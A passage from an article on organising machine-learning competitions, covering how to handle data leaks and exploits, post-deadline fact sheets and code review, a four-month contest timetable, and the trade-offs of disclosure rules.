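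Forbidding an exploit can require enforcement, and the ban needs to spell out from the start whether it covers values derived from the forbidden data. Another Zindi contest, on biodiversity, prohibited outside data and the use of coordinates in models. Four weeks in, meganomaly (2026) warned in *Action Required* that some entries seemed to be combining coordinates with outside records of where species occur. Entrants had about 36 hours to withdraw affected submissions or send in their code. One asked for all of their submissions to be removed and started again. Three days after the deadline, another asked whether distances calculated from coordinates were also forbidden, and learned that they were.

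Permitting an exploit is the hardest choice to defend, because the sponsor may pay for a useless model. A second ranking for teams that have not used the leak, as in the INFORMS contest, makes it easier to defend. Cancelling should be a last resort, but the rules need to allow for it. In its leak policy, Zindi reserves the right to update the training and test data or to close or relaunch a contest. Escalante and colleagues also recommend an appeal body, which is a good idea when the people who made a mistake also judge how serious it is.

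### After the deadline

Entrants can reveal more once the contest is over, but most soon move on. Escalante and colleagues advise organisers to collect fact sheets (short descriptions of each team's method) before revealing the final ranking, because losing teams have little reason to fill them in afterwards. In *Towards impactful challenges*, Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023) recommend a form that is anonymous by default and includes space for free comments. Their suggested questions cover methods, computing resources and how well the organisers ran the contest. It would also be useful to ask about anything suspicious in the data or scoring, since a low-ranked team answering anonymously has nothing to lose.

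Prizewinners should also hand in their code. Escalante and colleagues suggest letting other people review it before the organisers confirm the results. Such a review might have exposed the hidden answers in the PetFinder contest before anyone received a prize.

Releasing the test labels lets entrants check the examples on which they lost points, and it is the only measure here that lets them see wrong labels in the private test set directly. Researchers can then no longer use that set as a hidden benchmark, but an organiser with a second, reserve test set can keep it secret for later comparisons.

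If the labels turn out to be wrong, the organiser should publish a new ranking based on the corrected data alongside the original ranking. The rules should specify in advance which ranking decides the prizes. Otherwise, the organiser will have to choose between them already knowing who would gain.

Reporting scores separately for each source of data can reveal problems that affect every team. In PhysioNet's 2025 contest, the median score was only 1.4% lower on test data than on validation data from the same source. On data from another study, ELSA-Brasil, it was 64% lower, falling from 0.279 to 0.100. A single average would have hidden how poorly the programs transferred.

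Finally, the post-competition report should name the faults. Marot and colleagues advise keeping a log of important events during the contest, including any reset after a flaw. Other organisers could use such records. *Data Leakage in Test set* (2024), written by an entrant in another contest that the ITU ran on Zindi, reported that the order of the test examples revealed their classes, and cited a perfect score as evidence. That was in November 2024, six days before the contest closed. The aquaculture contest, which the ITU also helped to run, opened with almost the same fault 19 months later. A prominent account of the first leak might have prompted the organisers to shuffle the rows.

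### A four-month timetable

To fit the measures into a 17-week contest, an organiser with 3,000 labelled test examples could use 500 for the trial phase, 500 for the public leaderboard, 1,000 for the private ranking and 1,000 as a reserve.

| Time | What happens | Faults it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 5 weeks before opening | Organisers run trivial predictions, train models on suspect information and hold the inverted competition. | Leaks, shortcuts and bad metrics |
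| 4 weeks before opening | Ten volunteers complete a dry run. | Unclear rules and errors in the scoring code |
| Weeks 1 to 5 | Public trial. Teams get the scoring code and must make one working entry to be eligible for prizes. | Wrong training labels, obvious leaks and exploitable metrics |
| Week 6 | The contest pauses. Organisers release version 2 of the data and fix the metric. | Faults reported near the end of the trial |
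| Weeks 7 to 12 | Official phase. Organisers announce numbered corrections every two weeks. | Rarer label errors and subtler leaks |
| Weeks 13 to 17 | Data freeze. Organisers change only what would affect the prizes and log everything else. | Serious leaks |
| Weeks 18 to 20 | All teams complete fact sheets, and reviewers read the leading teams' code. | Exploits that nobody reported |
| Weeks 21 to 24 | Organisers publish provisional ranks and the private test labels, and allow two weeks for objections. | Wrong test labels |
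| By week 36 | Organisers publish the report and the corrected data. | The same faults in later contests |

The trial examples can join the training data in week 6. The freeze starts five weeks before the close, which would be too early if most teams waited until the last month to download the data, but the required trial entry gives them a reason to start sooner. This timetable leaves teams only 11 weeks with the official data, slightly less than the 90 days that Escalante and colleagues give as an example. A third of the test examples may also go unused until after the contest.

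### Fairness and disclosure

Some entrants will object, with reason, that changing the data is unfair to those who started early. A team that trained a large model in week 2 may have to pay to train it again in week 7. Escalante and colleagues note that entrants usually accept early changes more readily than late ones, and they doubt that a minor correction in the last few days is worth the trouble. But leaving a known fault in place is also unfair, especially to teams that haven't heard about it. Publishing the dates of possible changes before the contest opens is probably the best compromise, because teams can then decide whether to do expensive work before the data are final.

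Requiring teams to publish their code can discourage people from entering, according to Escalante and colleagues, who advise placing such demands only on winners. Marot and colleagues distinguish between publishing code and giving it to the organisers, which a company may find easier to accept. Disclosure matters most in contests with large prizes, which attract more entrants. Escalante and colleagues note that some of these entrants may care more about the money and exploit loopholes without telling anyone.

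An organiser can use the detection formula to estimate roughly how many teams a disclosure rule could drive away before it stops helping. In the earlier example with 100 independent teams, 30% of those that noticed a fault reported it, and the chance of at least one report was 45%. If a disclosure rule doubled the reporting rate to 60% but drove away ten teams, that chance would rise to 66%. If it drove away half of the teams, the chance would be 45%, the same as without the rule.
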